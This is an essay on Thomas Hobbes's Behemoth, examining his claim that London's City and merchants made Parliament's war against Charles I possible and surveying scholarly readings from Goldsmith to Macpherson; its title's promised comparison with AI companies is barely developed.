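# Hobbes's Behemoth on London's Merchants as a Cause of the English Civil War, and What the Case Suggests about AI Companies

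## The war, the City of London and the book

*Behemoth* is a history of the English Civil War in dialogue form, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) wrote in about 1668. The war between Charles I and his Parliament broke out in 1642 and led to the King's execution in 1649. Hobbes thought that Parliament could not have fought the war without the City of London, and that merchants backed rebellion because they hated taxes and thought only of immediate profit. The charge also bears on what the rich companies that build AI might do in a political crisis.

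### From rule without Parliament to civil war

Charles dissolved Parliament in 1629 and did not call another for eleven years. Parliament met only when the king summoned it, but by long custom he needed its consent for new taxes. He therefore relied on customs duties and on old royal rights that his lawyers revived or stretched. The most notorious was ship money, a levy that earlier rulers had raised from the ports in wartime and that Charles extended to the inland counties in 1635. His church policy also made enemies. William Laud, the Archbishop of Canterbury, favoured ceremony and strong bishops, which the stricter Protestants, or puritans, saw as a drift back towards Catholicism.

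The arrangement worked until Charles tried something similar in Scotland, which he ruled as a separate kingdom. In 1637 he ordered the Scottish church to use a new prayer book on English lines. The Scots refused, abolished their bishops and raised an army. Charles fought them in 1639 and 1640, in the Bishops' Wars, and could not afford either campaign. In the spring of 1640 he called a Parliament to pay for the second, but dissolved it after three weeks when it wanted to discuss grievances first. He lost the second war, and a Scottish army occupied Northumberland and County Durham. Larminie (2021) explains in *Customs duties, political grievances and cross-border relations* that the army's presence forced the King to call another Parliament and kept him from easily dismissing it. Members who wanted their grievances settled had good reason to befriend the Scots and prolong the peace talks.

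The new assembly, later called the Long Parliament, met on 3 November 1640. Within a year it had outlawed ship money, had the King's chief minister, the Earl of Strafford, executed, and won an act that forbade the King to dissolve it without its consent. Charles gave way on all of this, and the crisis might have ended there if Catholics in Ireland had not rebelled in October 1641. Both King and Parliament wanted to send an army, but the King's opponents would not trust him to command it. England had no standing army, only county militias, so the quarrel over who appointed the officers was about who ruled the country.

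On 4 January 1642 Charles went to the House of Commons with armed men to arrest five of its leaders. They had already left, and they spent the next week hiding in the City. The King abandoned his capital for Hampton Court. In March Parliament took command of the militia by an ordinance to which he had not agreed, and in August he raised his standard at Nottingham, the formal start of the war. The main events from then to 1660 were these:

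- **1645:** Parliament forms the New Model Army, a national force under central command, which beats the King at Naseby.
- **1646:** Charles surrenders to the Scots, and the first civil war ends.
- **August 1647:** The New Model Army, by now at odds with Parliament and the City, marches into London.
- **1648:** The army defeats a second royalist rising. In December it expels its opponents from the Commons, leaving a remnant that contemporaries nicknamed the Rump.
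- **30 January 1649:** Charles dies on the scaffold. The Rump goes on to abolish the monarchy.
- **1653:** Oliver Cromwell, the army's commander, expels the Rump and later becomes Lord Protector.
- **1658:** Cromwell dies, and his son Richard fails to hold power.
- **1660:** Charles II, the dead King's son, returns from exile.

### The City and the companies

Accounts of the war use "London" in two senses. One is the whole built-up area, including Westminster, where King and Parliament sat, and Southwark across the river. Battlefields Trust's *London and the outbreak of the Civil War* puts its population at about 375,000, perhaps 7 per cent of the national total, and describes it as the country's largest port and chief money market. Downs's *Mobilizing the Metropolis* (2015) gives Norwich, the second city, some 32,000 people in 1622.

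The other is the City, the corporation that governed the old walled town and a few districts just outside it. A corporation was a body that the law treated as one person under a royal charter, so it could own land, borrow and go to court in its own name. The City was led by the Lord Mayor, who held office for a year, and twenty-six aldermen, who served for life and had the final say in choosing new aldermen. The Common Council, an elected assembly, made the City's local laws, but the Lord Mayor and aldermen decided what it discussed and could veto what it did. The History of London's *Towards Civil War* counts 237 council members in 1640. Common Hall was a much larger meeting that the Lord Mayor summoned when he chose and that drew thousands in the 1640s.

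In 1640 a few dozen rich men spoke for the City, and most of them were loyal to the King. According to the Battlefields Trust, elections on 21 December 1641 gave the King's opponents a majority on the Common Council, and they began moving power away from the aldermen. In August 1642 Parliament replaced the royalist Lord Mayor with its own supporter, Isaac Pennington. The City that helped Parliament fight was the same legal body Charles had dealt with two years earlier, but its leaders had changed. Downs argues against treating the capital as uniformly parliamentarian, because many Londoners stayed loyal to the King and others wanted peace for the sake of trade.

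Control of the City brought control of its trained bands, a part-time militia of householders or the substitutes they equipped. London's were the largest and best organised in England. They had about 6,000 men in four regiments until February 1642, when the Common Council enlarged them to 8,000 in six. The next month the Council chose a committee to command them, which both Houses of Parliament approved. Some of these men had already publicly sided with Parliament. When the five members returned to Westminster by river on 11 January, the diarist and MP Simonds D'Ewes counted eight companies, 2,400 men, guarding Parliament by land. Downs puts the combined force, including the suburban regiments and new auxiliaries, at more than 20,000 by late 1643.

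The City was distinct from the livery companies inside it. London had more than a hundred of these companies, including the Mercers, Grocers, Drapers and Fishmongers, and they descended from medieval guilds. They regulated trades, supported members who fell into poverty and held property. The twelve grandest supplied many of the aldermen and Lord Mayors, and Common Hall was an assembly of liverymen, the senior members of all the companies. By the seventeenth century a man's company was a poor guide to his business, and a Fishmonger might never have sold fish.

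Each overseas trading company held a royal charter that gave its members the sole right to trade with some part of the world. The Merchant Adventurers exported cloth to the Low Countries and Germany, the Levant Company traded with the Ottoman Empire, and the East India Company, founded in 1600, traded beyond the Cape of Good Hope. In some companies, each merchant traded on his own account under common rules, while the East India Company pooled its investors' money in a joint stock. All of them depended on the Crown for their monopolies, which gave their leading men a reason to stay on good terms with it.

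The City, the merchants and the companies were distinct, although their membership overlapped. One rich merchant could belong to a livery company and two or three trading companies and also sit as an alderman. But a loan from the City, a loan from the Drapers and a loan from an East India trader came from different funds and needed different people's consent. The word "corporation" can also cause confusion, because in Hobbes's day it applied to towns as well as companies. *Behemoth* accuses the City, other trading towns and merchants in general, but it does not accuse the chartered trading companies by name.

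### How the Crown borrowed

The Crown's income grew under the early Stuarts. Collegiate Academy's *Government and law* (2020), a set of school notes, puts it at £350,000 a year in 1603, when Charles's father, James I, came to the throne, and about £1,000,000 by the later 1630s. That was enough for peacetime but far too little for war. England had no central bank and no regular market in government debt, so a king who needed money quickly had to ask people who had it, many of whom lived in London.

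The Crown's most convenient lenders were the customs farmers, a syndicate of merchants who leased the right to collect customs duties. They paid the Crown a fixed annual rent and kept whatever they collected above it. Larminie records that in December 1627 Sir John Wolstenholme and his partners renewed their lease of the "great customs" for two years at £150,000 a year. Three months later the Crown cut this to a single year at £140,000 for as long as war with France and Spain lasted, because the fighting was bad for trade. The farmers often paid the rent before they had collected the duties, which amounted to an interest-free loan. They also made formal loans at interest, which the History Learning Site puts at £120,000 between 1621 and 1625.

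Parliament had customarily granted each new king the main customs duties, known as tunnage and poundage, for life. In 1625 it declined to do this for Charles until he dealt with its grievances, and he collected the duties anyway. The farmers were therefore making their money from a tax that Parliament had not authorised, which left them legally exposed. In June 1641 the Commons of the Long Parliament declared Wolstenholme's son and his partners "delinquents", or offenders. They faced the loss of their estates, which Parliament commuted to a fine of £150,000. They had still not paid all of it when war broke out. According to Larminie, this left them in a dilemma, because the King might one day repay what they had lent him, while Parliament could seize their property at once.

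The Crown also borrowed from the City corporation, which raised the money from its citizens. The Crown's record gave the City little reason to lend. Sharpe, in *London and the Kingdom*, a history drawn mainly from the City's own archives, lists a loan of £60,000 early in Charles's reign, soon followed by a refusal. In 1628, under an agreement called the Royal Contract, Charles handed over Crown lands for the City to sell, largely to clear debts that he and his father had failed to repay. In 1635 one of his courts fined the City and ordered it to forfeit the estates in Ulster that it had settled at James's request. Charles also levied ship money, a tax first demanded from London and the other ports in 1634, and the merchant Richard Chambers challenged it in court.

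By 1640 the Crown and the City had little trust left in each other. When Charles asked for £100,000 for the Scottish war, the aldermen refused. Strafford suggested executing four of them, but Charles imprisoned the four instead. He also asked the livery companies, which replied that the confiscated Irish estates had used up their funds. According to The History of London, he eventually got £50,000. Most of the men who refused him were still loyal two years later, so their refusal is weak evidence that they wanted to overthrow him. The events of the previous fifteen years could have made anyone hesitate to lend.

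### *Behemoth*

The book consists of four dialogues between two speakers called A and B. A remembers the war. B, who is younger, asks A to describe people's actions and their "Causes, Pretensions, Justice, Order, Artifice, and Event". This wording comes from *Tracts of Mr. Thomas Hobbs of Malmsbury*, the 1682 collection that contains the first authorised text. Readers generally take A for Hobbes, mostly rightly, though B has strong opinions and often draws the conclusion A has been leading him to. Vaughan (2003), in *The Audiences of Behemoth and the Politics of Conversation*, warns against reading the book as a plain history. In Vaughan's view, Hobbes was addressing both B inside the dialogue and the reader outside it, and was at least as interested in how people come by their political beliefs as in what happened.

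A's memories are a literary device as much as a source, since Hobbes spent the 1640s in exile in France. In a dedication to Lord Arlington, Charles II's secretary of state, Hobbes explained that the first dialogue contains the "seed" of the war, certain opinions in religion and politics, and the second its growth in the declarations that King and Parliament published against each other. He described the third and fourth as a very short summary of the war taken from a chronicle by James Heath, a royalist writer of the early 1660s. Seaward (2003), in *'Chief of the Ways of God'*, checked the text against its sources and found this description largely accurate. From the middle of the second dialogue Hobbes works through a printed collection of official papers, and from early in the third he mostly condenses Heath, often in the same words. The passages where he departs from Heath deserve attention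 because the opinions there are his own. The first dialogue owes much less to any narrative source, and only about three and a half of its 38 pages are narrative.

Scholars infer when Hobbes wrote *Behemoth*. Seaward argues that it teasingly repeats a line of Virgil that Bishop Bramhall had used in an attack on *Leviathan*, Hobbes's best-known book. In his reply to Bramhall, apparently written in 1668, Hobbes said he had first seen the attack only three months before. Vaughan allows a slightly wider range, 1668 to 1670. That fits what Hobbes's publisher, William Crooke, wrote in 1682, that Hobbes had given him the manuscript more than twelve years before.

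Hobbes wanted to print *Behemoth* and showed it to Charles II, but the King "flatly refused", as Hobbes told Crooke in June 1679. In 1673 Hobbes's friend John Aubrey had written to the philosopher John Locke that Charles liked the book extremely but dared not license it for fear of offending the bishops. Manuscript copies circulated anyway, and in 1679 unauthorised printings appeared, some under the title *The history of the civil wars of England from the year 1640-1660*. It was a good time to sell the book, because Parliament was trying to bar the King's Catholic brother from the succession and people were talking about civil war again. Vaughan counts five editions in just over a year, and one book-length rebuttal. Hobbes, who died in December 1679, told Aubrey he was sorry the book was out, chiefly because the King had never licensed it, and not because of the bad printing or the "foolish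 title".

Crooke published his own edition in 1682, using a copy handwritten by Hobbes's secretary. He claimed that the pirated versions contained over a thousand errors and left out whole lines in more than a hundred places. Some reference works date the book to 1681, but Crooke's title page is dated 1682, and the pirates had been selling the book for three years by then.

Even Crooke's text is confused in places. A better manuscript, with corrections that seem to be in Hobbes's hand, survives at St John's College, Oxford. The German sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies published a transcription of it in 1889, with modernised spelling and some mistakes, and publishers reissued it in 1969 and 1990 without correcting the mistakes. Paul Seaward's edition, *Behemoth, or, The Long Parliament* (Clarendon Press, 2010), is the first full scholarly one, though some library catalogues date it to 2009.

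## What Behemoth says about London and its merchants

In *Behemoth*, reprinted in the Victorian collection *The English works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury*, Hobbes scatters his case against the City across the four dialogues in remarks of a sentence or two. Speaker A makes most of the remarks about merchants' motives, while speaker B makes the boldest statements about how much Parliament needed London.

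### Money, and seven kinds of seducer

B first asks how the King could fail when the county militias together would have made an army of 60,000 men. A replies that the militias did not obey the King, because the people "were corrupted generally". B persists that enough loyal men must have remained to stop the others from uniting. A agrees that Charles might have had enough soldiers if he had had money, since hardly any of the common people cared much about either cause and they would have fought for anyone who offered pay or plunder. But his treasury was very low, and his enemies "had the command of the purses" of London, of most other cities and corporate towns, and of many private people.

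In this answer, A says that the King's enemies controlled the City's money, but he doesn't say what merchants wanted or how willingly the money's owners gave it. He mentions taxes as a pretext that the King's enemies used to win support.

When B asks who corrupted the people, A names seven groups:

1. Presbyterian ministers, who claimed a right from God to govern their own parishes and, through their assembly, the whole nation.
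2. Catholics, who still believed that the Pope ought to govern England.
3. Independents, Anabaptists, Quakers and other sects, who wanted liberty in religion and came into the open only after the troubles had begun.
4. Gentlemen who had read Greek and Roman authors in their youth and learned to call popular government liberty and monarchy tyranny. They dominated the House of Commons.
5. London and "other great towns of trade", which admired the prosperity of the Low Countries after their revolt from the King of Spain and were inclined to think that a similar change of government would enrich them too.
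6. Men who had wasted their fortunes or thought them too small for their talents, along with a larger number of able-bodied poor who saw no honest way to earn their bread. They longed for a war and mostly served whichever side had more money.
7. The people in general, who did not know their duty to the King and thought that nobody could take their property without their consent, even for the common safety.

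A uses "the Low Countries" to mean the Dutch, who had thrown off Spanish rule and built a rich trading republic. He gives the English towns a single sentence, in which he says, mildly, that they were "inclined to think" a certain way about what would make them rich. He names no merchant who held this opinion and no pamphlet that argued for it. Crooke's edition has "pay and plunder" where the Victorian text has "pay or plunder", but the accusation against the towns is worded identically in both.

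A also doesn't mention taxes when he accuses the towns. In this list, he presents reluctance to pay as a failing of the people in general, who thought the fittest man for Parliament was the one most averse to granting money. B says similarly in the third dialogue that country freeholders, as well as town tradesmen, usually elected the men most opposed to subsidies, the taxes that Parliament granted to the Crown. If nearly everyone disliked paying, that dislike cannot by itself explain why London turned against the King.

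### Crowds, guards and the Tower

For most of the second dialogue, London's main role is to supply crowds. Early in the Long Parliament, the Commons released William Prynne, Henry Burton and John Bastwick, whom the King's government had imprisoned for seditious writing and preaching. Londoners received them in triumph. According to A, the leaders of the Commons concluded that they had "a great and tumultuous party" to call on. A says that members of the Commons then arranged for crowds to come to Westminster, where they shouted for justice against Strafford, and he thinks the crowds frightened the Lords into condemning him.

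After the King tried to arrest the five members in January 1642, the Commons took refuge in the City. A says that they stayed there "not above two or three days", though it was nearer a week. Parliament then asked for a guard from the City under the Earl of Essex, who later became Parliament's first general. B sees no reason to insist on London men under Essex unless Parliament meant to use the guard against the King. A agrees, and says that Parliament wanted Charles to take it that way. The City also petitioned the King to put the Tower of London, the fortress and arsenal beside the City, into trustworthy hands. A assumes that members of the Commons were behind this petition ("put upon it, no doubt"), but he gives no evidence.

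In these scenes the City provides people and a safe place to meet, while politicians at Westminster give the directions. A calls the crowds "common people" or "rabble" and does not connect them with merchants. He reports that the common people cheered Charles on his return from Scotland in November 1641 as if he were the best loved of all kings. Six weeks later crowds were cheering his opponents. A does not explain the change or consider that the two crowds may have been made up of different people.

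Behemoth returns to money in its account of early 1642, when Parliament, with the King's assent, offered investors 2.5 million acres of Irish land to pay for the reconquest of Ireland. Prices ran from £200 for a thousand acres in Ulster to £600 in Leinster. A few months later, as both sides prepared for war, Parliament asked its supporters for cash and silver plate. It promised 8 per cent interest on the cash, and an extra twelve pence an ounce on the plate for the workmanship. A recites these terms without mentioning merchants, though the offers would have been Hobbes's best evidence if he wanted to show that hope of gain drew merchants into the war.

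His one direct comment on the City in this dialogue is an insult. Parliament had claimed, among other things, that it could depose the King when it liked, and B asks whether London could swallow that. A replies that it could swallow more if need be, because London has "a great belly, but no palate nor taste of right and wrong". The image suggests that London has an appetite but no political convictions. This is hard to reconcile with the opening list, where the trading towns do have a political opinion, which is that they would do better under a government like the Dutch one.

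### Who paid, and who fought

At the end of the second dialogue, B wonders how the King could raise an army against Parliament's, which was supported by "the great purse of the city of London" and contributions from almost every corporate town. He begins the third with the same puzzle, since Parliament had as much money and as many men as those towns could provide, "which was more than they needed".

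A's answer is more measured. He says that neither side had much money of its own and that both relied on their supporters, though Parliament had "a mighty great advantage" in this. The King's friends were lords and gentlemen who each paid for a number of horsemen, and Charles also borrowed against his jewels in the Low Countries. London and Parliament's party everywhere else contributed in return for the public faith, which was only Parliament's promise to repay. B asks what can be "public" in a civil war without the King. A concedes that the security was worthless but says it was good enough to fool "seditious blockheads" who cared more for change than for their peace or profit.

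The giving did not stay voluntary for long. By A's account, Parliament asked for contributions in June 1642, and in November it began to assess people who had given nothing, or too little for their means. The following March it imposed a weekly tax on the whole country that came to almost £33,000, or more than £1,700,000 a year. It also took the customs, the income from the King's lands and the estates of leading royalists, and later the bishops' estates. Within a year, the City's voluntary gifts and loans were one source of revenue among several, and some of what Londoners paid was compulsory and so is not evidence of their opinions.

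The third dialogue gives more detail about London's soldiers. In the autumn of 1642 the King advanced as far as Brentford, a few miles west of London. The City shut its shops in alarm, but Parliament called out the trained bands and the auxiliaries, and A says this force made Charles withdraw to Oxford. Parliament then had a twelve-mile line of defences built around London and its suburbs. A says many of Parliament's soldiers were London apprentices, who were too inexperienced to fear bullets properly and so were very hard to drive from the field. In 1644 the City raised a new army for Sir William Waller, another of Parliament's generals, after he had lost his old one. To pay for it, every citizen gave the value of one meal a week.

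### The exchange about merchants

The longest discussion of merchants interrupts the account of the 1643 campaign. The King was besieging Gloucester, which was close to surrender, when Essex relieved it. Essex's army had been wasting away until the trained bands and apprentices of London suddenly brought it back to strength. A reports that many people thought Charles could have beaten Parliament that year if the siege had not given it time to recruit.

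B generalizes that a long or dangerous rebellion can hardly arise without "some such overgrown city with an army or two in its belly". He appeals to "many examples in history" but names none.

B had said that long rebellions need cities. A adds that great capital cities "must needs be of the rebel party" when rebels claim to be acting on grievances. His reason is that the grievances are only taxes, and citizens, "that is, merchants", are "naturally mortal enemies" of taxes because their profession is private gain. Their only glory, he says, is to grow excessively rich by buying and selling.

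B objects that merchants are said to benefit the commonwealth more than any other calling, because they give work to the poor. A answers that they do it by "making poor people sell their labour to them at their own prices". He says that most of these workers could earn a better living in Bridewell, the London house of correction where the idle poor did forced labour, than by spinning and weaving. He adds that they can help themselves a little only by working carelessly, which disgraces English manufactures.

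This is a complaint about bargaining power. The merchant, as the buyer, sets the price, and the spinner has to accept it. A offers no wage figures, and the comparison with Bridewell may be no more than a bitter joke. The complaint also doesn't bear on what caused the war, since an employer who underpays his weavers could support either side. It answers the suggestion that merchants' usefulness might excuse them, and leaves them with no public merit to set against their dislike of tax.

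A then returns to rebellion and says that merchants are usually the first to encourage it, because they presume on their strength, and the first to repent, because the men who command that strength deceive them. He applies this to the City's surrender to the army in 1647, saying that most rich traders look only to "their present profit". Near the end of the book, after the City has refused a tax in 1660, B states the charge most bluntly, and A does not dispute it: "But for the city the Parliament never could have made the war".

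### The argument in steps

Put in order, with the speaker of each part, the argument runs like this:

1. Soldiers follow pay, because most common people cared little for either cause (A).
2. The King had almost no money and could expect more only from Parliament, which meant to keep him short (A).
3. Parliament's supporters could draw on the wealth of London and the other corporate towns (A and B).
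4. London could also supply armed men, stores and a defended base (A in his narrative, B as a rule about rebellions).
5. Without the City, therefore, Parliament could not have fought (B).
6. The citizens of a great capital are, in effect, its merchants (A).
7. Merchants live for private gain and so hate taxes by nature (A).
8. Rebels who complain of grievances are really complaining of taxes (A).
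9. Great capitals therefore side with such rebels (A).
10. Merchants who do this misjudge their own interest, because obedience to their lawful sovereign is what keeps their wealth safe (A).

Behemoth claims that London supplied men and a base, that Parliament could not have fought without the city's money, and that merchants had a motive for rebellion. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For instance, Parliament could have depended on money taken from unwilling lenders, and merchants could have hated taxes without affecting the war.

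The claim that London gave Parliament men and a base has the best support in the book, because A ties it to particular events at Brentford and Gloucester and to the army raised for Waller. The City had to side with Parliament for these things to happen, but its merchants need not have been the reason it did. The men A describes in the field are mostly militiamen and apprentices.

Parliament plausibly needed the City's money, but Hobbes does not prove it. He shows that Parliament was much richer than the King. To show that it could not have fought without London, he would have to rule out its other sources of money, and A lists many. The King's case also counts against B. Charles lacked London's support, yet A says that he built up a considerable army and grew stronger every day until Parliament brought in 21,000 Scots. A side could evidently start a war without the City's money, though it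 may have been unable to sustain one for years.

In the first dialogue, A says that Parliament would never have dared to fight if the King had not imposed the prayer book on Scotland. So London is one of at least two necessary conditions for the war that the speakers name. An event can have many necessary conditions, so B's remark does not single out the City as the main cause.

A later passage in Behemoth weakens the premise that soldiers follow pay. A says at the start that the common people would have taken either side, but in the third dialogue B describes Parliament's soldiers as "spitefully bent against the King", and A agrees that malice made them fight harder than the royalists. If spite brought many of them into the army, money mattered less for recruiting than A first said, though Parliament still had to feed and arm them.

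The claim about motive rests on the least evidence. A equates citizens with merchants as if by definition, but the City also contained shopkeepers, craftsmen, apprentices and labourers. He treats "the grievances are but taxes" as obvious, yet his own summary of the Grand Remonstrance, the list of complaints that the Commons drew up in late 1641, includes bishops, judges, cruel punishments and the dissolving of Parliaments, as well as ship money and an attempt to force a loan from London. Charles and the City did quarrel over ship money and the forced loan. These quarrels would have given A a specific reason for merchants to be angry, but he explains their anger by their nature instead.

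### Three accounts of the motive

A gives the towns three motives and never tries to combine them. In the opening list, they admire the Dutch and hope that a change of government will make them rich. In the exchange about 1643, they hate taxes. In the passage about 1647, they see only their immediate gain.

Hatred of taxes and short-sightedness fit together. In the first dialogue, A says it is prudent for private men to enrich themselves justly and moderately, but that a man who craftily withholds what the law requires him to pay does not understand what his own defence needs. On this view, a tax pays for protection, and a merchant who resists it saves a little now but risks losing everything in the disorder that follows. This is the most interesting part of the charge because it blames merchants for pursuing their interest badly.

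The Dutch example is harder to reconcile with the idea that these men looked only to present profit, since such men would hardly have risked a civil war for a gain that might take decades to arrive. Anyone who wants a different constitution because it has made another country prosperous is thinking about the long run, perhaps wrongly. When A reaches England's war with the Dutch in 1652, he talks about insulted ambassadors and Dutch greed for trade, but does not mention that English towns had once wanted to be like the Dutch.

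The people who lent on the public faith also don't behave like the merchants Hobbes describes. A says they cared more for change than for profit, the opposite of what he says about rich traders in 1647. He may have different people in mind, since the lenders came from all over England and many were not merchants, but London is the first place he names as a source of the money. B suggests another motive when he says Parliament's soldiers suspected the King's followers of hoping to get rich by plundering the City. A Londoner who believed that might have paid for an army simply to protect his property.

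A's account has most trouble explaining why the City went on paying. Its merchants were supposedly mortal enemies of taxes, yet they paid a weekly levy far heavier than ship money, and the City also taxed itself the value of one meal a week. A says that people accepted Parliament's taxes because they thought anything imposed by consent of Parliament was legal, and B concludes that it is easier to fool a multitude than any one man in it. But then the merchants objected to taxation without consent, a constitutional complaint they shared with much of the country. If A insists that they simply hated paying, he has to say that they rebelled because they hated taxes and then paid higher ones because they had been fooled, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against that.

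A wants the king to have enough ready money to raise an army and put down any rebellion, and he wants the universities to teach obedience. These remedies have little to do with merchants, and he suggests no measure against the City.

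## Whether Hobbes blames money or doctrine, and towns or companies

Hobbes's readers disagree about how much merchants matter to his explanation of the war. Some think he mainly blamed false beliefs about religion and government and treated money as a secondary cause. Others read him as an early observer of a commercial society whose new wealth had outgrown the old monarchy. Readers can also easily mistake whom he accuses. His attack on merchant companies appears in *Leviathan*, seventeen years before *Behemoth*, and accuses them of rigging prices.

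### The case for doctrine

Maurice Goldsmith, who introduced the 1969 reprint of *Behemoth*, held that for Hobbes the causes of the rebellion "were neither economic nor social; they were ideological" (reported in Slomp 2003, *Hobbes's Behemoth on Ambition, Greed, and Fear*). He contrasted Hobbes with James Harrington, a writer of the 1650s who explained the war by a shift in property ownership. Goldsmith thought Hobbes saw no such shift and did not regard history as a war between classes.

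The line in *Behemoth* that best supports Goldsmith is Hobbes's remark that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people". Mastnak (2003) reads it as Hobbes's general view that people act on their opinions, so whoever shapes opinion controls power. Hobbes was discussing the medieval Church, but he worded the remark to cover any ruler. It fits poorly with his claim that most common people would have fought for either side for pay, because such soldiers need only expect to be paid and need no opinion about who should govern.

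Readers also point to the space Hobbes gives to preachers, but space is a poor measure of how much he thought a group contributed to the war. Martinich (2003), in *Presbyterians in Behemoth*, notes that Hobbes names the Presbyterian clergy first among those who corrupted the people, well ahead of London. After listing seven groups, Hobbes discusses the Catholics and then the Presbyterians at length, while the trading towns get one sentence. But Mastnak observes that the Catholics, whom Hobbes discusses first, had only a marginal part in the war's outbreak.

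Hobbes's other writings are better evidence. In 1668, at about the time he wrote *Behemoth*, he published a Latin version of *Leviathan* that has, near the end of the book, a new account of the war. In that account, which Mastnak quotes, Hobbes traces the English troubles to democratic "principles" that people had learned from Aristotle and his Roman followers, and he does not mention merchants. He adds that arms cannot end disagreements of opinion, and that such evils have to be destroyed in the same way they arise.

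In chapter 29 of the English *Leviathan* of 1651, Hobbes comes close to ranking the diseases that weaken or dissolve a state. He begins with a ruler who accepts too little power, and most of the diseases that follow are false doctrines: that each man may judge good and evil for himself, that the sovereign is subject to the laws, that a subject's property is absolute, that sovereignty can be divided. He says that these are the diseases "of the greatest, and most present danger". Those he calls "not so great" include the difficulty of raising money, monopolies, and towns that have grown too large, which would include London.

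The same chapter has an early version of the charge that *Behemoth* makes against the "great towns of trade". Hobbes says he does not doubt that many men were content to see the late troubles in England because they wanted to imitate the Low Countries, and thought they need only change the form of government to grow rich. In 1651 he treated what looks like the most commercial accusation in *Behemoth* as an example of a bad political idea, and placed it in the first group of diseases, next to the harm done by reading Greek and Roman books. He blamed "many men" and did not mention towns.

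Mastnak goes further and argues that the trading towns hardly exist as a separate group in Hobbes's analysis. They "dissolve" into the religious and doctrinal groups, so a London citizen was dangerous because he was a Presbyterian or an admirer of popular government, not because of his trade. Mastnak adds that present-day research disputes this picture of the towns. The picture also fits badly with the exchange about 1643, in which A says that citizens hate taxes because their profession is private gain, a motive that does not depend on the sermons they had heard.

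### Greed, ambition and bad judgement

Stephen Holmes, who wrote the introduction to the 1990 reprint, agreed with Goldsmith that Hobbes did not give an economic explanation. But he doubted that *Behemoth* was merely the theory of *Leviathan* applied to events. Slomp reports that Holmes thought Hobbes had found a richer and odder range of motives in the war than his theory allowed for, and had shown many people to be incapable of calculation and "stupidly indifferent to self-preservation".

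Merchants are an awkward case for Holmes because they calculate all day and, Hobbes says, take pride in it. A merchant who misjudges what he gets for a tax is still reasoning about his interest, so better information could correct him much more easily than it could correct a fanatic who would gladly die for his cause.

Slomp tests *Behemoth* against the three causes of quarrel that Hobbes named in *Leviathan*: desire for gain, fear for one's safety, and desire for reputation. In *Behemoth*, the desire for reputation mostly takes the form of ambition, by which Hobbes means the desire to rule. Slomp finds ambition among the clergy, members of Parliament, the highly educated, senior officers and the nobility, but not among merchants, who were too absorbed in buying and selling to want office. She finds greed almost everywhere, in merchants, soldiers on both sides, the Scots, the clergy and whole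 nations. Slomp concludes that ambition drove the leaders of the rebellion and greed drove their followers, which places the merchants among the followers despite their unusual wealth.

Neither ambition nor greed was enough by itself. Hobbes writes that "ambition can do little without hands", and the ambitious found followers only because ordinary people did not know why they owed obedience. On Slomp's reading, greedy men would also have obeyed if they had understood what an army was for and why it had to be paid. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes relies on fear to keep people obedient. Slomp shows that he no longer trusted fear to do this by the time of *Behemoth*, because believers feared hell more than they feared the King, and merchants feared taxation more than disorder.

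She also distinguishes money as a motive from money as a means. A man who enlists for plunder is motivated by money, while the committee that hires him needs money whatever its members hope to achieve. "Money caused the war" could mean either, and Hobbes offers far more support for the second.

Slomp gives the deciding role to ignorance, which may well have been necessary for the war. But Hobbes says that perhaps not one man in ten thousand knew what right anyone had to command him, and if that was true in 1642, it was presumably true in 1632, when England was at peace. Because nearly everyone had been ignorant for decades, ignorance alone cannot explain why war came when it did, or why the City paid for one side.

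### Macpherson and his critics

The best-known economic reading is by C. B. Macpherson, a Canadian political theorist influenced by Marx, in *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* (1962). Taylor's *Thomas Hobbes, Political Economist* (2010) sets out the argument and the long dispute that followed. Macpherson defined a "possessive market society" as one in which people own their capacity to work and sell it like any other good, so that market relations shape nearly all other relations. He thought seventeenth-century England was close to this, with almost half its men working full-time for wages. He argued that Hobbes had mistaken the traits of the competitive, acquisitive people around him for human nature in general.

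Macpherson relied heavily on two lines in *Leviathan*. In one, Hobbes says that a man's worth is his price, meaning what others would give for the use of his power. In the other, from chapter 24, Hobbes calls labour a commodity that can be exchanged for benefit like anything else. Macpherson used *Behemoth* to show that Hobbes knew market society was new. He cited the passages about London's purse, the merchants' hatred of taxes and their power to set the wages of the poor, along with the popular belief that nobody could take a man's property without his consent. He concluded that Hobbes traced the war to the strength of market wealth and market morality, and saw the war as an attempt to replace the old constitution with one that suited the new interests.

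In a passage linking commerce to religion, Hobbes complains that the Presbyterian preachers condemned lust and swearing but hardly ever "the lucrative vices of men of trade or handicraft". He says this was a great relief to most citizens and to the people of market towns, and brought the preachers considerable profit. Macpherson inferred that the new religion appealed to traders partly because it left their business alone. Mastnak cites the same page to argue the opposite, that Hobbes's townsmen were really a religious party. Hobbes's words allow either reading, because he says the preaching suited tradesmen but does not say they became Presbyterians for that reason.

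Macpherson argues that Hobbes modelled human nature on a market society and that he blamed the Civil War on market wealth. Either claim could be true without the other. Most of Macpherson's critics attacked the first.

Berlin (1964), in *Hobbes, Locke and Professor Macpherson*, admired Macpherson's book but rejected its thesis. He argued that Hobbes had plenty of reasons to fear violence without studying merchants. Hobbes lived through religious wars that had begun long before his birth, and religious assassins had killed two kings of France and the Dutch leader William the Silent. Berlin thought Hobbes had sectarians and fanatics in mind, and that a man obsessed with economics would have written more about it. He conceded that people who sought to profit from the Civil War had doubtless affected Hobbes's view of human nature. He also complained that Macpherson combined remarks from different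 times into one coherent doctrine. This objection also applies to Macpherson's use of *Behemoth*, because the passages he joined come from separate conversations and Hobbes never connects them.

Macpherson thought Hobbes had overlooked that men of property could stick together as a class and keep order without an all-powerful sovereign. Berlin replied that such solidarity is impossible for the people Hobbes describes, who will trample on one another unless somebody stops them. A's merchants behave as Berlin would expect. They resemble one another because each wants the same private gain, and A never shows them acting on a common plan.

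The historian Keith Thomas answered Macpherson in 1965 with a study of Hobbes's social attitudes. According to Taylor, Thomas found a much more traditional thinker, whose views on economic questions were "fundamentally ambivalent". In Hobbes's state the sovereign decides how much honour people deserve, whatever their market price, and public relief limits the market's effect on the poor. Thomas also thought the line about a man's worth and his price was too short and isolated to support Macpherson's reading. *The Social Context of Hobbes's Political Thought* (2014) draws on fifty years of research in social history and concludes, against Macpherson, that England did not have a possessive market society. It portrays Hobbes as a man of the middling sort who sympathised with the aristocracy and the court.

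None of this settles whether Hobbes blamed the war on commercial wealth. He could have held a traditional view of society and thought that merchants had wrecked it, and a man with courtly sympathies might have been especially ready to think so. Leo Strauss, whose 1936 book on Hobbes influenced Macpherson, had already concluded, in Taylor's summary, that Hobbes condemned the greed and sedition of the English middle class but wanted a society built on its thrift and industry.

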